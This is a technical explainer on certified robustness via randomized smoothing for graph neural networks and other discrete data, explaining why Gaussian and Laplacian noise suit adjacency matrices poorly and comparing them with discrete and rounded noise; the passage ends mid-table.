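# Randomized smoothing for graphs and other discrete data: why Gaussian and Laplacian noise do not fit, and what replaces them

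## Randomized smoothing and graphs as binary data

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose answers come with a proof of stability. A program makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies every copy and returns the most common class. When one class wins by a wide enough margin, a short calculation gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the result. The method comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how little a published statistic reveals about any one person, and most early work on it concerned images. An image is a list of real numbers, so the noise was also real-valued, either Gaussian (the bell curve) or Laplacian (a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails).

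A graph's structure is a list of yes-or-no entries that record whether each pair of nodes is joined by an edge, and an attacker changes the graph by flipping entries. Sentences are also discrete, because they draw on a fixed vocabulary. Since about 2019, researchers have therefore designed noise for discrete data that flips entries, hides parts of the input or swaps one word for another.

### How a few edges mislead a graph neural network

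A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as its input. Each node starts with a list of numbers, its features; for a scientific paper, these may record which words of a dictionary occur in it. Each layer replaces a node's features with a weighted sum of its own features and those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function. In the graph convolutional network, a standard design, neighbour j has weight 1/√(d_i · d_j) in the sum at node i, where d is a node's degree (its number of edges) plus one for the node itself. The table of edges therefore determines which nodes contribute to each sum and how much. To classify nodes, the network computes a class from each node's final features. To classify a whole graph, it first pools the features of all the nodes into a single list.

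An extra edge in such a network reduces the weights of a node's existing inputs and adds another node's features to the average. If a paper has a single citation link, then d = 2 and the paper's own features have weight 1/2. When an attacker adds a link, d rises to 3, the paper's own weight drops to 1/3, the old neighbour's weight drops by about 18%, and the features of a node chosen by the attacker enter the average. With two layers, the attacker can affect the target's final features without changing its own edges, because edges at its neighbours also affect them.

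In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann presented what they describe as the first study of attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features. Their algorithm, Nettack, searches for changes to edges and features that make a network misclassify a chosen node. According to the survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018), the altered graph must preserve characteristics such as the distribution of node degrees and the way features occur together, so that the changes are hard to notice. Zügner and colleagues found that attacks computed against one model also worked on others, and that they worked even when the attacker knew only part of the graph. The survey also covers concurrent work by Dai and colleagues, who changed only edges, chose them by reinforcement learning, and succeeded against both node and graph classification. *Adversarial Graph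 Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still includes Nettack among the attacks it compares.

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of a GNN that detects fake news on a social network, where the people spreading the news have a strong incentive to add or remove connections. Graph algorithms other than neural networks are vulnerable too. *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies algorithms that divide a graph into densely connected groups. An attacker can use fake or compromised accounts to change a small number of well-chosen edges and so split a real group or merge nodes that don't belong together.

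Later attacks have broken many defences that withstood the attacks known at the time, especially in image classification. This is the main reason to want a proof of robustness.

### The attacker's budget

A proof has to cover a definite set of attacks, and the natural way to define one for graphs is to count the edges the attacker changes. A graph's adjacency matrix has one row and one column per node, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. In an undirected graph each pair of nodes appears twice in the matrix, so Jia and colleagues keep one entry per pair and write the structure of a graph with n nodes as a binary vector x with n(n − 1)/2 entries. They write the attack as a second binary vector δ, with a 1 at each pair the attacker changes. The attacked graph is x ⊕ δ, where ⊕ (exclusive or) flips those entries from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The number of ones in δ, its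 l0 norm, is the number of edges the attacker has added or removed. It is also the Hamming distance between the two graphs, the number of entries in which they differ.

Cora-ML, a citation graph that recurs throughout this literature, has 2,810 nodes, which are machine-learning papers, and 7,981 undirected edges, which are citations. The usual task is to predict each paper's topic. There are 2,810 × 2,809 / 2 = 3,946,645 pairs of nodes, so roughly one entry in 495 is a 1, and the average paper has just under six neighbours. An attacker who flips one entry can produce 3,946,645 different graphs. Two flips give about 7.8 trillion further graphs, and five flips about 8 × 10³⁰. Running the network on every graph within the budget is therefore infeasible for all but the smallest budgets.

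The usual threat model lets the attacker flip any entries in the graph, up to a total budget r. Bojchevski and colleagues split this into two budgets, allowing at most r_a additions and r_d deletions, and cover the single-budget case by checking every combination with r_a + r_d = r. They apply the same definitions to binary node features. Other threat models also cap the number of changes at each node. A global budget alone allows stronger attacks, so a guarantee against it is more valuable but harder to obtain. The guarantee must cover every set of flips within the budget, however the attacker finds them.

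All of this concerns test-time attacks, also known as evasion, in which the attacker alters the graph given to a trained model whose parameters stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data, so training produces a different model. Zügner and colleagues attacked graph networks in both ways. The two are easy to confuse on graphs because people often train and test a node classifier on the same graph. But a test-time certificate compares one fixed model's answers on two inputs, so it gives no protection if the flips were already there during training. Smoothing can also protect against some poisoning if the noise is applied to the training data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) does this for training labels that an attacker may have flipped.

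### The smoothed classifier and its certificate

Call the ordinary model f the base classifier. Let φ(x) be a noisy copy of the input x, drawn at random. The smoothed classifier g is then

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(φ(x)) = c) is largest.

For an image, φ adds a random number to every pixel. For a graph, it might add and remove edges. The vote share is the probability of the winning class. A certificate is a proof that g(x̃) = g(x) for every x̃ within a stated budget of x, and the certified radius is the largest budget for which this proof holds. The certificate applies only to g. One flip may well still change the base classifier's prediction f(x), but the majority vote over many noisy copies does not change within the certified radius.

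The argument works for any base classifier because it depends on the classifier only through one region, the set of noisy inputs to which the classifier assigns the winning class. Noisy copies of the clean input x follow one probability distribution and noisy copies of an attacked input x̃ follow another. The two overlap heavily if the noise is large compared with the attack. Suppose the region has probability at least 0.99 under the first distribution. Among all regions with at least that much probability, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing identifies the one with the least probability under the second distribution. This worst region is built by adding noisy inputs in decreasing order of likelihood ratio, their probability under the first distribution divided by their probability under the second, until their total probability under the first reaches 0.99. If the worst region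 has more than half the probability under the second distribution, then so does the real one, and the smoothed classifier g gives the same answer at x̃ as at x. Repeating the argument for the worst x̃ within the attack budget yields the certificate.

That argument does not depend on the architecture of f. Bojchevski and colleagues identify this as the advantage for graphs, since a direct analysis would have to follow each edge's effect through every layer of averaging. However, the certificate is conservative. The worst region may look nothing like the decision region of any real network, so g may be stable well beyond the certified radius.

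Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. It is not evidence that the present prediction is correct or that the input is clean. In their example, a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input is certified everywhere but useless. If an attacker altered the graph before it reached the model, the certificate may protect a wrong prediction. Papers therefore tend to report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that are both correctly classified and certified at a given radius. Some report the certified ratio, which is the share certified at that radius whether or not they are correctly classified.

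### From votes to a radius

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) estimates a neural network's vote share by sampling, because computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible noisy copy. This estimation step carries over to discrete data almost unchanged. The procedure starts with a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in the paper's experiments, and takes the most frequent class as the candidate. It then draws a fresh batch of n = 100,000 copies and counts the number k that the base classifier assigns to the candidate. The second batch has to be fresh because the candidate may have won the first partly by luck, which would inflate its count there.

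The raw fraction k/n won't do as the vote share, since it may lie above the true value by chance. The procedure replaces it with a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. If the true vote share is p, then k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The bound is the value of p at which a count of k or more would have probability exactly α, where α is the error rate one is willing to accept; any smaller p would make the observed count more surprising than that. Jia and colleagues write the same quantity as

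p_A = the α-quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1,

a function that any statistics library provides. With α = 0.001, the value that Cohen and colleagues use, 99,100 votes out of 100,000 give p_A ≈ 0.990. Even a unanimous vote leaves the bound slightly below 1, which is one reason why large radii need many samples.

If p_A is above 1/2, the procedure converts it into a radius with a formula that depends on the noise. Otherwise it abstains. This rule is stricter than necessary when there are more than two classes. A class with 45% of the votes may be well ahead of others with 30% and 25%, yet it gets no certificate. Bojchevski and colleagues also give a version that bounds the shares of all classes at once and does better in such cases.

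The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, but only because the procedure relies on sampling. With α = 0.001, the procedure has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning a radius within which g is not constant, whatever the attacker does. Cohen and colleagues note that g can behave differently from the program that approximates it. An attacker who stays inside the radius cannot change the majority, but may bring the vote close to a tie, and a program that decides from a limited sample will then often abstain.

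### The Gaussian and Laplacian radii

For continuous inputs the conversion formulas are short. Suppose φ adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then gives the same answer for every perturbation whose l2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or ordinary distance) is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Their general theorem also contains an upper bound p_B on the share of the runner-up, with R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Setting p_B = 1 − p_A gives the short form, and Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, remark that implementations usually do exactly that. The result is tight: for any perturbation longer than R there is some base classifier with the same vote share whose smoothed answer changes,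 so nobody can enlarge the radius without assuming something about f.

Laplacian noise of scale λ, with density proportional to exp(−|z|/λ) in each coordinate, goes with the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. The radius is

R = −λ · log(2(1 − p_A)),

with the natural logarithm. Yang and colleagues credit this formula to Teng and colleagues (2019) and rederive it by a method of their own; *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reaches the same expression by treating the search for the worst base classifier as an optimization problem. It is tight as well.

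| Vote share p_A | Gaussian radius (l2) | Laplacian radius (l1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.67 σ | 0.69 λ |
| 0.90 | 1.28 σ | 1.61 λ |
| 0.99 | 2.33 σ | 3.91 λ |
| 0.999 | 3.09 σ | 6.21 λ |

The two columns measure different distances, so the larger numbers on the right do not make Laplacian noise the better choice. Both radii are zero at a vote share of one half and grow without limit as it approaches 1. Both are also proportional to the noise level, but more noise makes the copies harder for the base classifier to recognize. Cohen and colleagues train it on inputs with the same Gaussian noise for this reason, but accuracy still falls. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their best classifier for radius 0.5 used σ = 0.25 and had a certified accuracy of 49% at that radius and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For radius 3.0, the best classifier used σ = 1.00, and the figures fell to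 12% and 44%.

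## What real-valued noise does to an adjacency matrix

The researchers who first smoothed graphs briefly dismissed Gaussian and Laplacian noise, although a program can add either to the zeros and ones of a graph. Jia and colleagues call such noise "not semantically meaningful" for binary data. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, write that continuous noise is "not meaningful" for a binary vector of edges. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) describes Gaussian noise as "not a good choice" for graph structure. Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing*, go further and call continuous noise "not applicable" to discrete data, because a bit can only be flipped.

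Adding 0.37 to a 0 is ordinary arithmetic, and the certificate remains valid, so calling real-valued noise "not applicable" to an adjacency matrix overstates the case. The objection concerns the input that the base classifier receives. Jia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues count flipped entries because each flip represents an edge being added or removed. By the same standard, a noisy copy of a graph should be another graph that the classifier could have encountered.

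### A noisy matrix with four nodes

Take four papers with citation links between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. The program draws one Gaussian number with σ = 0.5 for each pair and leaves the diagonal alone. One possible result is:

| | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 | Paper 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 0 | 1 → 1.21 | 0 → 0.37 | 0 → −0.60 |
| Paper 2 | 1 → 1.21 | 0 | 1 → 0.52 | 0 → −0.14 |
| Paper 3 | 0 → 0.37 | 1 → 0.52 | 0 | 1 → 1.33 |
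| Paper 4 | 0 → −0.60 | 0 → −0.14 | 1 → 1.33 | 0 |

The three links have become six, because a Gaussian sample is almost never exactly zero. The entry between papers 1 and 3 is now 0.37, and the entry between papers 1 and 4 is −0.60. Neither value has a meaning in this data set, where one paper either cites another or does not. An entry of −0.60 would be just as meaningless for a chemical bond in a graph of atoms. A graph neural network that uses the negative entry in a weighted sum will subtract paper 4's features from those of paper 1's neighbours.

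The noise also destroys properties of the graph as a whole. In *DiGress*, a paper on generating graphs, Vignac, Krawczuk and colleagues (2022) point out that the noise produces a complete graph, in which connectivity and cycle counts have no useful definition. Every node is one step from every other, and links no longer mark out communities because every possible link is present, both within groups and between them.

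Some of the structure survives in a graph this small. The rows of the clean matrix sum to 1, 2, 2 and 1, and the rows of the noisy matrix sum to 0.98, 1.59, 2.22 and 0.59. A network that could handle fractions might still get useful information from these sums. The damage becomes severe as the number of nodes grows.

### Degrees and memory on Cora-ML

Each row of the Cora-ML matrix has 2,809 entries off the diagonal. The standard deviation of a sum of independent noise terms grows with the square root of their number, so with σ = 0.5 the total noise on a row has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2,809 = 26.5. The average paper has 5.7 links, so d = 6.7 in a graph convolutional network, and the noisy degree is Gaussian with mean 6.7 and standard deviation 26.5. It falls below zero with a probability of about 40%, or 47% for a paper with a single link. Laplacian noise of scale 0.5 has a larger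 standard deviation, 0.71 per entry, and raises the probability for the average paper to about 43%.

To get the weights 1/√(d_i · d_j), programs usually compute 1/√d for each node separately, but a negative d has no real square root. Numerical libraries then return NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN. Since the noise has linked every node to every other, one negative degree makes the output NaN at every node, and a single noisy copy of Cora-ML contains more than a thousand negative degrees. Taking the root of the product instead helps only when both degrees have the same sign, and in nearly half of all pairs of average nodes they don't. A degree just above zero also causes problems because it makes the weights extremely large.

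Some architectures sum the neighbours' features without normalizing them, which avoids the undefined square root. But with the noise added, each paper's sum also includes the feature vectors of about 2,800 unrelated papers, each with a random positive or negative weight, alongside those of its five or six actual neighbours.

A smaller σ would reduce these problems. With σ = 0.05, the total noise in a row has a standard deviation of only 2.65, and an average node's degree is rarely negative. But at a vote share of 0.99 the certified radius is 2.33σ, and changing one entry from 0 to 1 moves the matrix a distance of 1, so if σ is below 0.43 the guarantee does not cover even one flip. The value of 0.5 used here is therefore close to the smallest useful σ at that vote share.

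Losing the zeros also increases memory use and computation. Programs store a sparse matrix as a list of its nonzero entries. Cora-ML's matrix has about 16,000 of them, two for each edge, while the noisy matrix has about 7.9 million. Summing over neighbours therefore takes nearly 500 times as much work, and the program repeats it for each of perhaps 100,000 noisy copies. PubMed, another citation graph in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, has 19,717 nodes and 44,338 edges. Its matrix has fewer than 90,000 nonzero entries, but the noisy version has about 389 million, which take up about 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes each.

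### Clipping the noisy entries

An obvious repair is to clip the noisy matrix, setting negative entries to 0 and entries above 1 to 1. All degrees are then positive, so the square root exists, and we can at least read the entries as strengths between "no link" and "full link". Clipping does not affect the certificate, because it is a fixed operation that we can treat as the first step of the base classifier.

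Clipping removes the negative half of the noise and keeps the positive half, so the errors no longer cancel. At σ = 0.5, a pair without an edge has an average entry of 0.195 after clipping. An average paper in Cora-ML has about 2,803 such pairs, which contribute a total weight of roughly 550. Its citation links, which clipping weakens to an average of 0.80 each, contribute 4.6, less than 1% of the neighbourhood's total weight.

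About half of the absent links return to exactly 0, and the rest give each paper some 1,400 false neighbours. Around 64 of these false neighbours have an entry of exactly 1, the same as a noise-free link, compared with fewer than three of the paper's real links.

The degrees carry almost no information either. They all lie near 550, with a standard deviation of about 15 from the noise alone. If one paper has ten more citations than another, its expected clipped degree is only 6 higher. The convolution then gives each paper roughly the average of the entire graph, whatever its topic. The paper's own features have a weight of about 1/550, compared with 1/6.7 for an average paper in the clean graph.

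### Training on noisy matrices

So far the base classifier has been trained on clean graphs. Bojchevski and colleagues train theirs on inputs with their discrete noise, as Cohen and colleagues do with noisy images. Could a network also learn to use a Gaussian-noised matrix if it were trained on such matrices?

A single noisy entry is weak evidence of whether an edge exists. With σ = 0.5, an entry of value z is exp(4z − 2) times as likely to come from an edge as from a non-edge. But non-edges in Cora-ML outnumber edges by nearly 500 to 1, so an entry has to exceed about 2.05 before it is more likely to be an edge, and only 1.8% of the real edges end up that high. A neural network could recover more by combining many entries with the words in the papers, since papers on the same topic tend to cite each other, but it would have to learn this from the single graph in Cora-ML.

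Training can also reach an easier solution, in which the classifier ignores the matrix. A classifier that uses only each paper's own words gives the same answer on every noisy copy, so its vote share is 1. Its certificate would be correct but pointless, because edge flips could never affect its answer. A high certified radius under Gaussian noise would therefore need a second check that the network still uses the edges.

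No published experiment seems to have smoothed a graph classifier with Gaussian noise on the adjacency matrix and reported the accuracy. The papers that reject this noise argue from its properties and go straight to an alternative. The closest work is on privacy. *LinkTeller* (2021) presents an attack that recovers private edges from the outputs of a graph neural network, and considers adding Laplacian noise to every entry of the matrix as a defence. It argues that this would add weighted edges between almost every pair of nodes, require more memory and computation, and make both the matrix and the network trained on it much less useful. The paper does not measure these effects, because its own method, LapGraph, keeps only the largest noisy entries and turns them into ordinary edges, about as many as the original graph had. The same step would help little on Cora-ML at σ = 0.5, where only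 about 1,400 of the 7,981 entries kept would be real citations.

### Evidence from graph generation

Researchers have directly compared Gaussian and discrete noise in diffusion models that generate graphs. These models add noise to training graphs in many small steps until nothing recognizable remains, and a neural network learns to undo it. The trained model then generates a new graph by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Generation is a different task from smoothed classification, but both depend on whether a network can find structure in a noisy adjacency matrix.

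DiGress, a model by Vignac and colleagues, randomly adds and removes edges, or changes their type if there are several types, such as single and double bonds. For comparison, they built ConGress, which has the same denoising network but uses Gaussian noise. They trained both models on two sets of 200 artificial graphs and three collections of molecules. For the artificial graphs, they counted how many of the generated graphs were valid, unique and new. For example, a graph meant to be planar is valid if it can be drawn without crossing edges. For the molecules, the figures below give the share that is chemically valid.

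| Training data | Gaussian noise (ConGress) | Discrete noise (DiGress) |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs with planted communities, up to 200 nodes | 0% | 74% |
| Planar graphs, 64 nodes | 0% | 75% |
| QM9, molecules of up to 9 heavy atoms | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| MOSES, small drug-like molecules | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| GuacaMol, larger molecules | 0.1% | 85.2% |

On small molecules the two models perform almost equally well, although the Gaussian model took 7.2 hours of training to reach 99% validity on QM9 and the discrete model took 1.0 hour. On larger graphs the Gaussian model fails completely. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, where the noise on a row grows with the number of nodes but the typical degree does not.

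*Diffusion Models for Graphs Benefit From Discrete State Spaces* (Haefeli, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar comparison. Its discrete noise flips every entry with the same probability until each pair of nodes has an even chance of an edge. The comparison measured the distance between generated and real graphs in node degrees, clustering (how often a node's neighbours are also linked to each other) and the frequency of small patterns of four nodes. On two sets of graphs with at most 20 nodes, the average distance was 0.178 for an existing Gaussian model using 1,000 denoising steps and 0.024 for a discrete model with the same architecture using 32. In another test on one of these sets, with a different architecture, the discrete model reached its best quality at 48 steps, and the Gaussian one was still worse after 1,024.

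The first of these gaps may be overstated, because Haefeli and colleagues could not reproduce the Gaussian model's published results with its own code, and the published average of 0.031 is close to 0.024. The speed advantage does not depend on that figure. By the end of the noising process, their noise also leaves a graph where half of all node pairs have an edge, so it destroys sparsity about as thoroughly as clipped Gaussian noise. If it still works better, keeping the entries at 0 or 1 helps in itself, at least on graphs of this size.

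These results helped make discrete noise the usual choice. *Do Graph Diffusion Models Accurately Capture and Generate Substructure Distributions?* (2025) describes Gaussian noise as "inherently misaligned with the discrete nature of graphs". Some papers still use continuous noise. *Graph Guided Diffusion* (2025) accepts that discrete methods suit sparse graphs but uses continuous ones because their gradients help steer the model towards graphs that meet a given constraint. *Dynamic Generation of Multi-LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) designs communication links between language-model agents by rescaling the matrix entries to −1 and 1, adding Gaussian noise and training a network to predict the clean matrix.

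The strongest evidence on this side is in *Efficient Graph Generation via Direct Prediction and Flow Matching* (Lu, 2026). Lu's model, DiGFM, starts from a matrix of Gaussian noise. At each step, a graph transformer predicts the finished graph, with every entry between 0 and 1, and the model moves the noisy matrix towards that prediction. It turns values above 0.5 into edges and the rest into non-edges only at the end. Lu reports that DiGFM matches or outperforms earlier models, including discrete ones, and that 15 to 20 steps are enough on the general graph benchmarks. On QM9, 99.82% of the molecules it generates are valid.

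Lu attributes the weakness of earlier Gaussian models to what they learned to predict. Most of them, including ConGress, predicted the added noise or a related quantity, whereas discrete models such as DiGress predict the clean graph. If Lu is right, Vignac and colleagues changed both the noise and the prediction target, and their table overstates the effect of the noise alone. DiGress also had the advantage of computing structural descriptors from each noisy graph, which isn't possible when Gaussian noise gives every pair of nodes a real-valued edge.

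So a classifier could, in principle, still read a graph after Gaussian noise is added. It could first reconstruct the graph with a network like Lu's and then classify the reconstruction, and the certificate would still hold. This looks most plausible for classifying whole molecules, which are small and come in large collections from which a denoiser can learn. It looks much less plausible for node classification on a single large graph, where the denoiser would have one example to learn from and nearly four million pairs to process for each noisy copy. An ordinary graph convolutional network, which is what most people would want to certify, has no such reconstruction step. *DiPhon* (2026) notes that Gaussian noise pushes values outside the range from 0 to 1, so generative models have to project or threshold their output to get edge probabilities back. A generator can do that after denoising,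 but a classifier that clips its input does it while the noise is still there.

### Where Gaussian noise fits

Many graphs carry real-valued data, such as sensor temperatures, road travel times, or other measurements used as node features, and the objection does not apply to these. Adding 0.37 to a temperature gives another temperature. As long as the noise is small enough to keep the values plausible (a travel time can't be negative), the base classifier receives the kind of input it was built for. The l2 norm is also a reasonable measure of an attack on such data, because an attacker can change a value by a little or by a lot. The word features in Cora-ML are binary, so they raise the same difficulty as the edges.

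In a weighted graph, the effect of Gaussian noise depends on which entries receive it. Lu's matrices already hold continuous edge weights, and adding noise to the weights of existing roads changes the travel times but keeps the same road network. Adding noise to every pair of nodes, including those with no road between them, would again create a complete graph. Restricting the noise to existing edges avoids this, but the guarantee then covers only changes to their weights and doesn't cover an attacker who adds a road.

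A molecule has both continuous data, the positions of its atoms, and discrete data, the graph of its bonds. Several diffusion models generate molecules in three dimensions with Gaussian noise, but Vignac and colleagues remark that these models really produce point clouds, since they generate the positions and not the bond graph. Gaussian noise suits positions because an atom that moves by a tenth of its diameter is still in a possible place. A classifier that uses both positions and bonds could reasonably take Gaussian noise on the positions, but it would need discrete noise on the bonds.

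## What the continuous guarantee says about edge changes

A Gaussian certificate covers added and removed edges, even though the noisy matrices no longer describe graphs. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to every real vector within distance R of the input, and a graph with few enough flipped entries is one of those vectors. The remaining questions are how many flips a given radius covers and whether the same votes could support a better guarantee.

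### From distances to flips

A flip changes one entry by exactly 1. After r flips the squared changes add up to r, so the attacked graph lies at an l2 distance of √r from the original, and at an l1 distance of r. A Gaussian radius R therefore certifies r flips whenever √r < R, which means

r < R².

A Laplacian radius R certifies r flips whenever r < R. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses the Gaussian rule as the baseline for its own discrete certificate. Converting the l2 radius to a number of flips loses nothing, because on binary vectors each number of flips corresponds to exactly one l2 distance.

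With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.99, R is 1.16 and R² is 1.35, so the certificate covers one flip. If the vote share stays at 0.99 under heavier noise, doubling σ doubles R and quadruples R² to about 5.4, so the certificate covers five flips.

Measuring the flips in l1 gives a weaker guarantee than measuring them in l2. A theorem of Yang and colleagues implies that Gaussian noise has the same radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), against l1 attacks as against l2 attacks. In l1, r therefore has to be below R, which at σ = 1 guarantees two flips instead of five.

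The l2 ball also contains many matrices that no attacker can submit. For images, Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, 25 levels in 100 pixels, or 8 levels in 1,000. An attacker who flips edges can only make the first kind of change, which moves an entry across its full range. Restricting the calculation to binary attacks still would not enlarge the certificate for Gaussian noise, because the worst-case vote share depends on the attack only through its l2 length, and the tightness that Cohen and colleagues proved holds for each perturbation separately, binary or not. Any improvement requires more information about the base classifier.

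### Rounding the noisy entries

A simple base classifier can round its noisy input. It sets every entry above 0.5 to 1 and every other entry to 0, then passes the result to an ordinary graph neural network. A noisy value of 0.5 is equally likely whether the clean entry is 0 or 1, so 0.5 is the natural threshold when edges and non-edges count equally.

A clean 0 then becomes a 1 if its noise exceeds 0.5, and a clean 1 becomes a 0 if its noise is −0.5 or lower. Both events have the same probability, since the noise is symmetric, and each entry has its own independent noise. What reaches the network is therefore exactly the original graph after bit-flip noise, which flips each entry independently with probability p, where

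p = Φ(−1/(2σ)) for Gaussian noise,

p = ½ · exp(−1/(2λ)) for Laplacian noise.

Lee and colleagues state the Gaussian case in terms of the probability of keeping an entry. With σ = 0.5, the flip probability is Φ(−1) = 0.159. The program could skip the Gaussian step and draw the flips directly, and the samples would have the same distribution.

The same votes now support two certificates. The Gaussian certificate treats the rounding as part of the base classifier and uses the Gaussian formula. The discrete certificate treats the rounding as part of the noise and applies the Neyman–Pearson argument to bits. At a vote share of 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the Gaussian certificate guarantees that the winning class keeps at least 0.63 of the vote after one flip and 0.31 after two. The discrete certificate guarantees at least 0.95 after one flip, 0.72 after two and 0.37 after three. Since the guaranteed share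 must stay above one half, the Gaussian certificate covers one flip and the discrete certificate covers two.

Other noise levels show the same gap:

| σ | Flip probability p | Flips certified, Gaussian formula | Flips certified, discrete calculation | Expected false edges on Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.023 | 0 | 1 | 90,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 1 | 2 | 625,000 |
| 1 | 0.309 | 5 | 9 | 1,215,000 |

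All rows assume a vote share of 0.99, which is harder to reach further down the table. The first row is perhaps the most useful in practice. Rounding lowers the smallest σ that certifies a single flip from 0.43 to about 0.24.

Rounding makes every entry 0 or 1 and every degree positive again, but the last column shows that it still leaves many entries wrong. At σ = 0.5 it flips about 626,000 of Cora-ML's entries, adding some 625,000 false edges and deleting about 1,270 real ones. Only about one in a hundred of the resulting edges is a citation, and the average paper has 450 neighbours instead of fewer than six.

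### Why the discrete certificate is never worse

Both certificates come from a search for the worst base classifier that agrees with the observed vote share. The Gaussian search covers all functions of a real-valued matrix, while the discrete search covers only those that round the matrix first, so the discrete minimum can't be lower than the Gaussian one. Lee and colleagues give this argument, which holds for any vote share, any σ and any set of flips.

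The Gaussian formula guards against the worst-case base classifier. Suppose the attacker adds one edge, which changes an entry from 0 to 1. The worst classifier ignores the rest of the graph and checks whether the noisy value of that entry is at most 1.16. This happens with probability 0.99 on the clean graph, as required, and 0.63 on the attacked graph, where the value is centred on 1. If the attacker adds two edges, the worst classifier checks whether the sum of the two noisy values is at most 1.64, which has probability 0.99 before the attack and 0.31 after it.

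Neither test works after rounding. The first has to separate 1.1 from 1.2, and both round to 1. Once the values are bits, a classifier does the most damage by withholding its vote on some of the copies where both attacked entries are 1. These copies make up 2.5% of the samples from the clean graph, and the classifier has to withhold its vote on about 40% of them to bring the vote share down to 0.99. On the attacked graph they make up 71% of the samples, so the class loses 28% of the vote and keeps a majority. The discrete certificate accounts for the fact that rounding removes the fine detail a hostile classifier would have exploited.

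Clipping merges all values above 1 but keeps the fractions, so the exact bound for a clipped model after one added edge is 0.78, between 0.63 for raw noise and 0.95 for rounded noise. A clipped model with a vote share of 0.99 still isn't certified against a second flip.

### Laplacian noise and separate flips

With λ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.99, Laplacian noise has a radius of 1.96, just short of the 2 needed to cover two flips. The formula in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* gives a vote share of at least 0.93 after an l1 change of 1 and at least 0.46 after a change of 2. Rounding turns this noise into bit flips with p = 0.184, for which the discrete calculation gives at least 0.96 after one flip and 0.80 after two. At these settings, the continuous guarantee again covers one flip, while the discrete one covers two.

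The comparison is less clean than in the Gaussian case, however. Yang and colleagues show that the Laplacian radius is tight for the l1 ball, but the attack that makes it tight puts the entire change into one entry. At a distance of 2, that means moving a 0 to a 2, which no flip can do. Two separate flips have the same l1 length but are easier to withstand. Redoing the Neyman–Pearson calculation for two flips gives a bound of about 0.56 for an unrounded classifier, which is still a majority. The unrounded classifier was therefore already safe against the second flip, but the radius formula doesn't show this because it also covers attacks that are impossible on binary data. Rounding still raises the bound from 0.56 to 0.80, but it doesn't add a third flip to the guarantee, since the rounded bound at three flips is only 0.44.

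The guarantee for Laplacian noise has two separate sources of slack, the shape of the l1 ball and the fine detail in the entries. Only the second applies to Gaussian noise.

### When the base classifier does not round

The discrete certificate assumes that the base classifier sees only the rounded matrix. If the network reads the real values, the discrete bound does not apply and could be false. For example, the classifier that adds two noisy real-valued entries and compares the sum with 1.64 has a vote share of 0.99 on the clean graph but loses its majority after two flips, so a discrete certificate for two flips would be wrong. For an unrestricted network at σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.99 can certify at most one flip.

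Rounding has a drawback, because a network that reads the raw values has more information about which edges are real and may win a higher share of the votes. But to certify two flips at σ = 0.5, that network needs a vote share above 0.9977, while the rounded model needs only 0.982. The raw model can therefore misclassify at most about 1 noisy copy in 430, compared with about 1 in 56 for the rounded model. The theorem doesn't determine whether the extra information makes up for the stricter threshold, which depends on the data and the network.

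Lee and colleagues treat rounding as one example of tightening a certificate by assuming something about the base classifier. Their other example is a decision tree that uses each input bit at most once. For such a tree, a program can work through the branches and compute the exact worst outcome of any r flips. They tested this on Bace, a collection of molecules, each described by 1,024 bits that record which chemical substructures are present. On a scale from 0 to 1, the exact worst-case probabilities differed from the general discrete bounds by an average of 0.36 for one flip and 0.40 for two, so the discrete certificate is itself far from the truth for some models.

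### The two certificates on images

The cleanest test of the rounding argument is on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Lee and colleagues made each pixel black or white and trained a small convolutional network on images in which each pixel was flipped with probability 0.2, which corresponds to σ = 0.59. They computed both certificates for this network. For comparison, they also trained the same architecture on images with Gaussian noise at that σ and no rounding. The table gives the certified accuracy in per cent for each number of flipped pixels.

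| Noise the network reads | Certificate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
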